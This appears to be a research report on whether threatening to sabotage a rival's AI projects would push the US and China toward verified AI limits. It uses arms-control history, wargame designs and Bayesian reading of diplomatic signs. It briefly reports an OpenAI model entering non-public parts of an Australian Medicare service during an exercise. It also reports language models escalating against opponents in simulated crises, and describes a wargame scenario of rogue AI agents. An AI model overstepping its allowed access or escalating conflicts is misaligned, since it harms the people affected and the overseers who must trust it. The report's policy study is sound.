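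Coe and Vaynman test the theory on negotiations in three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The superpowers accepted inspections for the 1987 missile treaty after American officials devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

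Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's most useful case for studying threats. While inspectors searched for banned weapons, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams, and the office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved that office, Saddam's palaces or similar sites. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed them to protect the regime and, by the later years, had no weapons to hide.

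They add that Iraq would otherwise have accepted the inspections and avoided the 2003 war. This is harder to establish, because the recordings Pauly studied show that Saddam also doubted that cooperation would end the sanctions. But the case supports the narrower claim that a threat can make inspections more dangerous for the state that allows them.

The same problem arises with MAIM, whose supporters expect fear of sabotage to make governments open their data centres. But inspectors would learn the layout, power supply and security arrangements of buildings their own government had threatened to attack. The threat therefore gives the target a reason to keep inspectors out as well as to prove its innocence.

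Which reason prevails may depend on whether engineers can find an equivalent of the missile sensor for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip location checks and inspections by AI systems. A neutral inspectorate could also help if both sides trusted it to report only violations, although Iraq had good reason to distrust the inspectors sent there.

Coe and Vaynman's theory extends to near equals, since they get much the same results in an appendix that allows both sides to arm. They also expect an open society to want inspections more than a closed one, because the closed society can already learn a great deal about its rival without them. This suggests that Washington would press for AI inspections harder than Beijing, though Chinese companies narrow the gap in openness when they publish their models.

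### Technologies that are hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off severe. They classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, some in more than one period, by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and by how widely armed forces and businesses use them. The more widely they use a technology, the more secrets an inspector can pick up.

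| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the technology creates few obstacles to limits. | Warships and aircraft: states check limits through intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones and, since 1970, space technology: agreements almost never emerge. |

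Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, which covers technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. The only agreement in that zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. States could tolerate nuclear inspections because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's army or the rest of its economy. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because companies and armed forces use the same systems, and inspectors would need access to code that might expose both.

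The evidence for this is thinner than it looks. Only five of their cases fall in the dead zone. They also excluded technologies that merely improve other weapons, because governments seldom have much reason to limit these and including them would have biased the test in the theory's favor. Their later chapter for Kreps and colleagues describes AI as this kind of enabling technology, so their forecast for AI extends the theory beyond the cases they tested.

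The theory also assumes that an agreement would ban military uses and permit civilian ones. A limit on the largest AI projects, whoever runs them, would not require anyone to distinguish military from civilian use. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles in the interwar years to make armies easier to monitor, but at an enormous cost to their economies. Capping the largest AI projects would cost less, because people could keep using existing AI. Inspectors would still have to distinguish a forbidden project from ordinary work in the same data centre. The theory is therefore a stronger argument against treaties on military AI than against treaties on the scale of AI development.

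For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules about conduct, which a rival can observe without inspecting code. The understanding on military AI that American officials reported from the Shenzhen summit would be such a rule.

### Can rivals see each other's progress?

A state that threatens to sabotage dangerous AI projects must be able to identify them. In his AI Frontiers commentary, Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that it could. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can achieve more with less computing power. A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. The work takes place in many laboratories at once. Espionage can also provoke a crisis, because an agent sent to monitor a project can steal from it.

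Arnold's example of the first problem is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than comparable American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. He also describes the opposite error, in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips and prepare sabotage, but China is only building a national cloud service. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

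Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, but MAIM has to work despite it. They also say that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. A few months might be enough to disable a data centre, but it is very little time to negotiate a treaty.

In the model of two governments that each choose to pause or advance, a threat of sabotage that would lower the target's payoff by 4 raised what each government would give up for verification from 1 to 3. That result assumed the sabotage would hit half of the programs that advance and none of those that pause. If bad intelligence means that it also hits 30 per cent of paused programs, the figure drops to 1 + (0.5 − 0.3) × 4, or 1.8.

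### Preventive attack

A threat of sabotage can fail, and the state that made it may then carry it out. A preventive attack is one a state launches to weaken a rival before an expected danger arrives, as Israel did at Osirak. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to others. They set out the variables that shape this risk, and much depends on leaders' beliefs about how powerful the technology will be.

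Mueller also stresses the role of leaders' beliefs. The AI race could cause such an attack only if leaders became frightened or confident enough to consider one and then concluded that it would serve their interests. They might reach that point even over a weapon that engineers know is impossible, so Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do. This advice is a problem for MAIM's supporters, because their case for sabotage depends on persuading governments that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival. As more governments come to believe this, the threat of sabotage becomes more credible, but the temptation to strike first also grows.

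The nuclear record gives some reassurance about open attacks. The states whose nuclear facilities were bombed in peacetime, such as Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. An open strike on Chinese or American data centres would be far riskier than any of these raids. The record offers much less evidence about covert sabotage, which leaders might consider safe until someone traced it to them.

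China may also have little desire to attack. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to use it better. Sabotage would then destroy the work it hoped to copy.

### Closer analogues

American–Soviet arms control resembles the AI rivalry in several ways that most nuclear cases do not. The two sides were near equals, each could destroy the other, and any limits had to bind both. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* also considers countries other than the superpowers and finds that governments have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, so a hostile climate is weak evidence that agreement is unattainable.

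A signed arms limit is also weak evidence that fear produced it. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration combined several aims in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, including stability and advantage over the Soviet Union. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible, which fits Gorbachev's part in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

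The best match for AI rivalry in this history may be the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers tried to limit three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, so the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle banned. Washington refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. A 1984 report by the Reagan administration concluded that inspections close enough to settle such questions would expose military and commercial secrets.

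Bad relations do not easily explain why the first talks stalled. Vaynman and Volpe point out that this happened before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June of that year. Comparing the two negotiations holds the rivals and the political climate nearly constant while varying the technology. The comparison suggests that even when both sides fear an arms race, they will not agree to limits that neither can check.

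Cyber sabotage resembles the threat in MAIM more closely than an air raid does. Any delay the Stuxnet worm caused Iran did not last, since the American estimate of Iran's breakout time had fallen to two or three months by early 2013. Nobody can say how much the worm contributed to the 2015 deal. Iran was also far weaker than the suspected attackers.

American controls on chip exports are a poor test of threats, although they involve the right countries and technology. They mainly deny China equipment, whatever it decides about limits on AI, so China could not have ended them just by agreeing to pause. In their 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe judge that the controls had not stopped China from moving towards rough parity. The two governments can still keep talking while one restricts the other, as they did in November 2026.

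### Which findings carry over?

The table sorts the main findings about nuclear and other threats by how well their conditions survive the move to AI.

| Finding | Does it apply to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Targets yield more readily when they believe that compliance will bring safety. | Carries over | A government fears punishment after yielding whatever the technology. The assurance may be harder to give, because a rival could misread a harmless AI project. |
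| Foreign pressure hardens public opinion against the rival's demands. | Probably carries over | Chinese respondents reacted this way to American trade and currency pressure, but no experiment has tested limits on AI. |
| Studies of crises miss the cases that threats prevented. | Carries over | Selection may be worse for AI, because a rival can abandon a project without anyone outside noticing. |
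| Shows of force make threats more successful. | May reverse | A nuclear-armed target can answer with a show of force of its own. |
| Threatened sanctions discourage dependent countries from starting programs. | May reverse | China has already started, and restrictions give it a reason to build its own chips. |
| Governments accept inspectors at civilian plants. | May reverse | AI inspections could expose far more than nuclear ones. |
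| Raids on facilities cause modest delays. | Uncertain | Copies of a model would survive a raid, but replacing advanced chips could take years. |

The nuclear studies do not cover threats against private companies or sabotage by an attacker whom the target cannot identify. They also provide little evidence about rivals who each believe that the first to succeed will dominate the other for good. The closest case is from 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and proposed international control of atomic energy, with punishment for violators. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. Stalin may have rejected the inspections, the punishment or the prospect of a lasting American lead, and one case is not enough to tell which mattered most.

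## What can wargames, experiments with officials and forecasts add?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project, so past cases cannot test such a threat directly. The closest thing to one came from a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whose report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) set off headlines in early September about striking Chinese data centres. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, notes that nothing has happened. The CNAS summary is milder than the headlines and recommends that American policymakers hold an exercise to explore at what point, and by what means, they might act to keep China from reaching AGI.

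If the US government ran that exercise and Beijing heard about it, Chinese leaders might take it as a threat. Researchers can run a similar exercise without that risk to study how people respond to a hypothetical threat.

### Wargames as experiments

In a Hoover Institution interview, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider says a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends wargames for studying rare events and subjects where evidence is hard to observe.

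Organisers usually run a wargame only once or twice, which is too few times to test a causal claim. If a game includes a threat and the talks collapse, nobody knows whether they would have collapsed anyway. In *Next-generation wargames*, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues advocate a more experimental approach, in which researchers run the same game many times and change one feature. To test a threat, researchers would give every team the same account of an AI race and warn a random half that the rival will sabotage their largest project unless they accept limits. They would then compare what the two groups were willing to sign.

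Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum used this approach in *Evidence of the unthinkable* to study whether low-yield and other specialised nuclear weapons make players more willing to cross the nuclear threshold. Their online game, SIGNAL, can supply data from thousands of plays. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied a question closer to sabotage in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a wargame with 580 players. They varied whether a team could hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, though some delegated or automated the decision to launch. Teams that were confident in their hacking tools posed the greater danger, because they attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. A government that prepares to sabotage AI projects might also be tempted to attack more aggressively.

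War on the Rocks reports that most of the self-described analytic wargames its contributors reviewed had not properly tested for statistical significance, accounted for bias or run enough comparison games. Players' careers, cultures and tolerance for risk also affect how they play, so a game with a dozen players from one ministry may show little more than how people in that ministry think.

### Games about the AI race

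RAND runs the largest series of games, in which players advise a fictional president during a crisis over AGI. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes a scenario in which players learn that China has begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

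Across six runs, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hold back its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage favoured more aggressive responses. This supports Mueller's point that leaders' beliefs about the technology drive the risk of attack. But the players chose their own beliefs, so the result may only show that people who are already hawkish worry more about China. Every group faced the same scenario and played the American side, so the runs don't show how a threatened Chinese government would respond.

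In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone. Covert sabotage may therefore provoke a response against someone other than the saboteur.

The moderator of a wargame decides some of its results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of the game Intelligence Rising with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had risen. The team's decision is evidence of how people with those backgrounds behave, but the higher odds are an assumption made by the game's designers.

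In one tabletop exercise on the AI race, an alarmed American government led an international pause that held. In another, an alarmed Chinese government could not get a treaty because it had little to offer a leading United States, and missiles destroyed data centres during the game. Bargaining power may explain the different outcomes, but each version was played only once, so the difference could just as easily come from who was playing.

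Researchers can also use games to test formal theories. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both do better by cooperating, yet each sabotages the other if they interact only once. Experiments could check whether human players also sabotage each other in a single encounter, and whether they stop when they expect to meet again.

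### Do officials react like everyone else?

A survey experiment costs far less than a wargame, but its respondents are usually members of the public, who do not negotiate treaties. Reddie (2024) also lists the choice between elite and ordinary players as an open problem in wargaming.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared how political elites and the public responded to 162 experimental treatments. He concluded that political scientists overstate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. Many differences in attitudes came from elites' age, sex, education and similar characteristics, not from their expertise. But this doesn't show that an official who has read secret intelligence about a rival's data centres would react like a student who has read a paragraph about them.

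Officials also respond to public opinion. In experiments that Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo ran for *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it. If the same holds for arms control in a democracy, a threat that hardens public opinion against an agreement would also make leaders less willing to sign it.

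Recruiting officials is the main difficulty. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with a total of 119 officials, analysts and other experts. If all 119 took a survey experiment and half read about a threat, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the average) or larger. Detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation would take nearly 800 people. Asking each official to judge several randomly varied scenarios yields more data, but those who see many versions may guess the purpose of the study.

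Even when researchers randomly assign people to read about a threat or not, the two groups may imagine situations that differ in more than the threat. People who read that a rival has threatened sabotage may also infer that relations have collapsed or that their own program is close to success. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey analysed this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). Researchers can reduce it by telling both groups how relations stand and how advanced each program is, though respondents may still read more into the threat.

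### Conditional forecasts

Researchers can also ask forecasters to estimate the probability that by 2030 the United States and China will agree to limit AI, both if Washington threatens to sabotage Chinese projects and if it does not. Forecasters can draw on knowledge that no dataset records. But the difference between the two estimates is not the effect of the threat.

Suppose a forecaster thinks relations are equally likely to be tense or calm over the next few years, and holds these beliefs:

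| | Tense relations | Calm relations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Washington makes the threat | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of an agreement with the threat | 15% | 45% |
| Chance of an agreement without it | 10% | 40% |

Suppose a forecaster believes that a threat raises the chance of agreement by five percentage points whatever the state of relations. She could still put the chance of agreement at 18 per cent with a threat and 28 per cent without one, because she expects threats mostly when relations are tense and agreement is less likely anyway. She thinks relations would be tense in 89 per cent of cases with a threat and 39 per cent of cases without one. A reader who subtracted one forecast from the other would wrongly conclude that she thinks threats make agreement less likely.

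More accurate forecasters would not solve this, because both answers follow correctly from her beliefs. Researchers need to ask about tense and calm relations separately and weight the answers by how likely each kind of relations is, which gives 30 per cent with a threat and 25 per cent without. They could instead ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether Washington made the threat, so that the threat revealed nothing about relations.

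Both approaches measure the forecaster's beliefs about cause, which may be wrong. Those beliefs are hard to check because organisers can score only the forecast whose condition comes true. In this example, a threat would occur less than a quarter of the time, so organisers would need about 220 similar rivalries to score fifty forecasts that assume a threat, and the world has only one or two. Conditional forecasts are therefore most useful for recording what experts believe before a study, so that researchers can compare those beliefs with the results.

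### Language models as players

Language models can play thousands of games cheaply, and two wargames organised at George Mason University show how researchers have used them. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human security council and an AI one faced the same Taiwan crisis in December 2023. Human players representing China responded to each council separately, so the two crises could diverge after the first turn, and later differences between the councils partly reflected China's different responses to them. In the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés played against an off-the-shelf AI system in an Arctic crisis to test whether it could credibly imitate a state. Experienced officers may find an AI adversary credible even if it chooses differently from the government it imitates.

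To compare people and models directly, both must play the same game. *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024) simulated a crisis over Taiwan with players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared such teams, 214 national security experts in all, with OpenAI models of the time. Models and people agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive. When a model simulated the discussion within a team, its imaginary players agreed with one another too easily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. A study of threats needs choices to vary with the players' character, because threats may work on cautious leaders and provoke bold ones.

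More recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, have played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. They answered threats with counter-escalation more often than with compliance, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent. In Sechser's historical collection, targets complied with 41 per cent of threats. The settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but a simulation in which no player accommodates its opponent can't be used to identify which threats make a government yield.

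The choice of AI model can also distort a result. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) has each AI company's own model play that company. If the DeepSeek player behaved differently from the others, nobody could tell whether the role or the model was responsible. Rotating the models through all the roles would separate the two effects.

Models do better at predicting ordinary survey experiments. Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions of the effects in 70 American experiments correlated strongly (0.85) with the measured effects, but tended to be too large. In a study of threats, models are thus useful for finding confusing instructions and loopholes before people play. Their predictions can be tested against the players' decisions, but should not replace those decisions.

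### A specimen design

The following experiment would test whether a threat of sabotage changes what a government's advisers will accept. The researchers would publish every design choice before the first game.

| Choice | What the researchers fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Players | Teams of three current or former officials and AI or security specialists, each acting as the leadership of a country in an AI race |
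| Common information | The same briefing on both programs, the state of relations and the rival's record of keeping promises |
| Treatment | A random third of teams receive no threat. A third receive a threat to sabotage their largest AI project unless they accept limits. A third receive that threat with a promise of no sabotage if they comply. |
| Rival | Scripted moves, identical except for the treatment |
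| Main outcome | The most intrusive inspection the team will accept if the rival accepts the same, from 0 (none) to 6 (inspectors permanently in data centres). Walking out counts as 0. |
| Second outcome | The share of the team's budget it spends on hiding and protecting its project |

Each team states the inspection it would accept once before the treatment and again at the end. For team *i*, the researchers then estimate

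*Y*ᵢ = *a* + *b*₁*T*ᵢ + *b*₂*A*ᵢ + *cX*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ,

where *Y*ᵢ is the final answer and *X*ᵢ the first one. *T*ᵢ is 1 for every threatened team, and *A*ᵢ is 1 for those that also receive the promise. The effect of the threat alone is *b*₁, and *b*₂ is what the promise adds. If Pauly is right about assurance, *b*₂ should be clearly positive.

The team is the unit of analysis, since three people who decide together supply one decision. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, with the 5 per cent significance level split between the two comparisons, each group needs 77 teams. If a team's first answer has a correlation of 0.6 with its last, controlling for the first cuts the number to 49. The three groups would then need 147 teams, or 441 players. At two hours each, they would play for 882 hours, well below the 1,400 that RAND's players have already played.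 RAND's sessions averaged about thirteen people. Smaller teams produce more decisions from the same number of players, but they look less like a cabinet.

At the end the researchers ask whether each team believed the threat, but they keep the teams that doubted it in the main analysis. Dropping them would leave the threatened groups with teams unusually ready to believe threats and undo the balance that random assignment created. Even an estimate of *b*₁ near zero would make an effect much larger than a third of a standard deviation unlikely in either direction.

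A two-hour game cannot reproduce years of concealment, and players do not risk their careers or their country if they refuse. American players may also be poor judges of what Chinese leaders would accept. Repeating the experiment with Chinese specialists, in Chinese and with the same script, would show whether the two groups react to the threat in the same way.

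## Which early signs would show that deterrence against AI projects is helping or harming?

A government that threatens a rival's AI project will have to decide whether to repeat, soften or withdraw the threat long before anyone knows if a treaty will follow. Its leaders will have to judge from early signs, such as who attends the next talks or how the rival protects its data centres.

### What makes a sign useful

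Suppose the United States publicly threatens to sabotage any Chinese project that fully automates AI research. Compared with making no threat, this helps if it makes both governments more likely to accept limits subject to inspection within five years, and harms if it makes them less likely to. It may also make little difference, and researchers who ignore this possibility will credit the threat with meetings that would have happened anyway.

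A useful sign appears early enough to affect a decision. After Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, Iraq began expanding its secret nuclear program within months, but inspectors learned how large it was only after the 1991 war.

Letting foreign engineers take measurements inside a data centre is a sign of cooperation that is hard to fake. It gives up real secrets, which a government is unlikely to do for show. A minister's visit is weaker evidence because it requires little commitment. The threatening government also has reason to present any meeting as proof that pressure works, and the target may walk out of talks it wants in order to discourage further threats.

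Finally, the sign should be much more likely under one hypothesis than under the others. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a threatened country to harden its AI projects somewhat, and so do critics of MAIM. If both sides give hardening an 80 per cent chance, seeing it should not change either side's view. Attendance at talks can have the same problem. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. An American government planning sabotage would want that insight as much as one planning a treaty.

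### Eight signs and their rival readings

The table explains how each sign could mean that deterrence is helping or harming, and gives a possible cause unrelated to the threat. The delays are rough estimates of how long researchers would have to wait to see a change.

| Sign | If the threat helps | If the threat harms | Where to look | Likely delay | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
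| Replies to a stated red line | The target asks what the line covers or proposes a limit of its own. | The target crosses the line or answers with a threat of its own. | Official statements, leaks | Days to months | Leaders talk tough for a home audience. |
| Rank and regularity of officials in AI talks | Officials who can negotiate meet on schedule. | Sessions slip, or the officials sent have no authority. | Both governments' accounts of meetings | Months | Trade disputes or summits set the calendar. |
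| Verification on the agenda | Both governments list ways of checking limits. | One government removes the subject or refuses to discuss it. | Agendas, joint statements | Months | One government opposes regulation of any kind. |
| Joint technical work on inspection | Engineers from both countries test a method on real equipment. | Governments forbid their engineers to take part. | Research papers, institutes' announcements | One to two years | Money or visas run short. |
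| Use of the incident channel | Each side sends alerts and answers them promptly. | One side stays silent about a serious incident or uses an alert to accuse the other. | Official confirmation, leaks | Unknown until an incident occurs | No incident is serious enough, or the governments use the channel in secret. |
| Dispersal, hardening or secrecy of data centres | Protection grows modestly, and everyday services stay open to checks. | Protection against attack grows much faster than before. | Satellite images, building permits, power contracts | One to three years | Companies fear theft or go where electricity is cheap. |
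| Limits on publication and researchers' travel | The rules stay the same or relax for joint work. | The rules tighten soon after the threat. | Papers, model releases, conference lists | Three months to a year | Companies protect trade secrets. |
| Domestic arguments that cite the foreign threat | Officials argue that limits would make an attack less likely. | Officials call limits surrender and ask for bigger budgets. | Speeches, party journals, budget debates | Weeks to months | Ministries and companies always cite rivals when they want money. |

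Angry replies to a red line mean little by themselves, since Weiss and Dafoe found that the Chinese public approves of bluster even when nothing follows it. A specific reply, such as a government asking whether a particular experiment would cross the line, is more useful because it shows that the government is considering how to stay below the line or how close it can safely go.

The rank of the delegates can also mislead, because a fall in rank could be a step forward. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that American officials' priority before the September summit was a working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. Such officials would rank below a treasury secretary. Researchers should record what the delegates may decide, whether they meet on schedule, and which ministry is in charge. Global Times' *China,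 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed the September exchange within the trade consultations. A quarrel over tariffs could therefore interrupt talks on AI.

Much of what governments call safety cooperation is not verification. Two countries can exchange methods for testing AI models without letting each other check anything. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. That would be a sensible beginning, but it requires so little of governments that they might do it whether or not a threat had influenced them. A joint trial of a device that could identify a forbidden training run without exposing the model would be much stronger evidence of a threat's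 influence. The sensor that made inspections possible under the 1987 missile treaty did a similar job.

The incident channel is hard to interpret as a sign because its threshold for alerts is still undefined. EconoTimes also reports that the two governments have not said who will staff the channel or what each should do after an alert. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington had proposed alerts for incidents that could affect national security, and it is unclear whether this one would qualify. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

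Until the two governments agree on a threshold, silence on the channel could mean calm, distrust or secret use. Their progress towards a threshold is a better sign, because agreeing on one would require them to discuss what their models can do and which failures they fear.

Hardening may be a defense against theft rather than a response to deterrent threats. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would do most to protect AI systems. Their top priorities included running models inside protected hardware and building tamper-resistant modules for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but the risk of theft is enough to explain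 much of this work.

Researchers can partly separate fear of theft from fear of sabotage by looking at what each measure protects. Encrypting a model's weights protects them from theft but does not protect a cooling system from sabotage. Duplicate power lines, spare cooling plants and underground halls mainly protect against attack or accident. If those measures spread faster at AI sites than at other large data centres after a threat, fear of sabotage becomes a more likely cause.

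The top priority in that survey was a national deterrence strategy, meaning government policies to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Software that searched for "deterrence" would mix up documents about this strategy, which protects AI projects, with documents about MAIM, which threatens them.

To show that deterrence is doing harm through domestic politics, researchers would need to find officials arguing that their country must speed up AI development or refuse inspections because a rival has threatened to attack its projects. Arguments about foreign competition are not enough, because politicians would make them without any threat of sabotage. For example, Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he says a slowdown would help China catch up.

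### A worked update

Suppose that when Washington makes its threat, a researcher thinks the threat has a 30 per cent chance of helping, a 30 per cent chance of harming and a 40 per cent chance of making little difference. For each case, she also writes down how likely the two governments are to put inspections on a joint agenda within a year. The table uses Bayes' rule to show what she should believe a year later.

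| | Threat helps | Little difference | Threat harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief when Washington makes the threat | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of inspections on a joint agenda within a year | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Belief if inspections are on the agenda | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| Belief if they are not | 25% | 42% | 33% |

If inspections appear on the agenda, the probability that the threat helps is 62 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.05)). In Collier's terms, their appearance would be close to a smoking gun. If they don't appear, her beliefs barely change, because she already thought inspections were unlikely.

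Suppose she then learns that China is hardening its data centres, which she thought 50 per cent likely if the threat helps, 40 per cent if it makes little difference and 80 per cent if it harms. The chance that the threat helps stays at 62 per cent, while the chance that it harms rises from 10 to 16 per cent. Harm remains unlikely because she had already found strong evidence against it.

The result depends on her estimates. If she had thought inspections only 15 per cent likely to appear on the agenda when threats help, then after seeing them there she would have put the probability that the threat helps at 45 per cent instead of 62. She should therefore ask people who disagree with her about threats for their own estimates, and check whether any sign would shift all their beliefs in the same direction.

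### Why signs with a common cause count once

This arithmetic assumes that the signs are independent once we know whether the threat helps or harms, but diplomatic signs often are not. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that one state visit produced the September agreements on the AI dialogue and the incident channel, as well as an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. If Xi had not made the visit, probably none of the three would have appeared that week.

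Suppose for simplicity that a threat either helps or harms, and that each is equally likely. The chance of a summit is 60 per cent if the threat helps and 30 per cent if it harms. If leaders meet, each of three announcements has a 90 per cent chance of appearing, because officials want to announce results from the trip. Without a summit, each has a 10 per cent chance. The table gives the resulting probability that the threat helps.

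| Announcements seen | Treating each as separate evidence | Allowing for the summit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 63% |
| Two | 74% | 66% |
| Three | 83% | 67% |

A researcher who treats the summit's announcements as separate pieces of evidence becomes steadily more confident that the threat is helping, although she has learned only that the leaders met. The summit is only twice as likely if the threat helps, so if she started at 50 per cent, no number of routine announcements made there should raise her above 67 per cent. If the leaders had arranged the meeting before the threat, it would be about equally likely either way, and the announcements would be almost no evidence of whether the threat helps.

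The same problem arises among harmful signs. A spying scandal might lead a government to restrict researchers' travel, cancel joint technical work and hide the locations of data centres within a month. All three signs would come from one scandal, which might have happened without any threat. Before counting a sign, a researcher can ask whether both it and another sign would have been absent if a single event had not happened.

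### Signs of restraint by the threatening state

Whether a threat helps may depend on the assurance that comes with it, so researchers also need to watch the government that made the threat. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They distinguish costly signals, which reveal or change a government's incentives by making it give something up, from foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared act very difficult or impossible.

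A public pledge is a costly signal if breaking it would damage the government's reputation. But Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive government could make the pledge, wait until it dominated its rivals, and then break it. If dominance were worth 100 to that government and its reputation 10, the pledge would not stop it. A restrained government and an aggressive one would both make the pledge, so rivals could learn very little from it about which kind they faced. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country gained from it.

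Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a loss that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has become far more powerful. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government that means its promise today later changes its mind or loses office, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal.

They leave open that restraint could work. Rivals may doubt that AI can bring dominance, that the United States is close to achieving it, or that Washington would use it against them, and the more they doubt, the less reassurance they need. A promise may also need to last only until rivals catch up.

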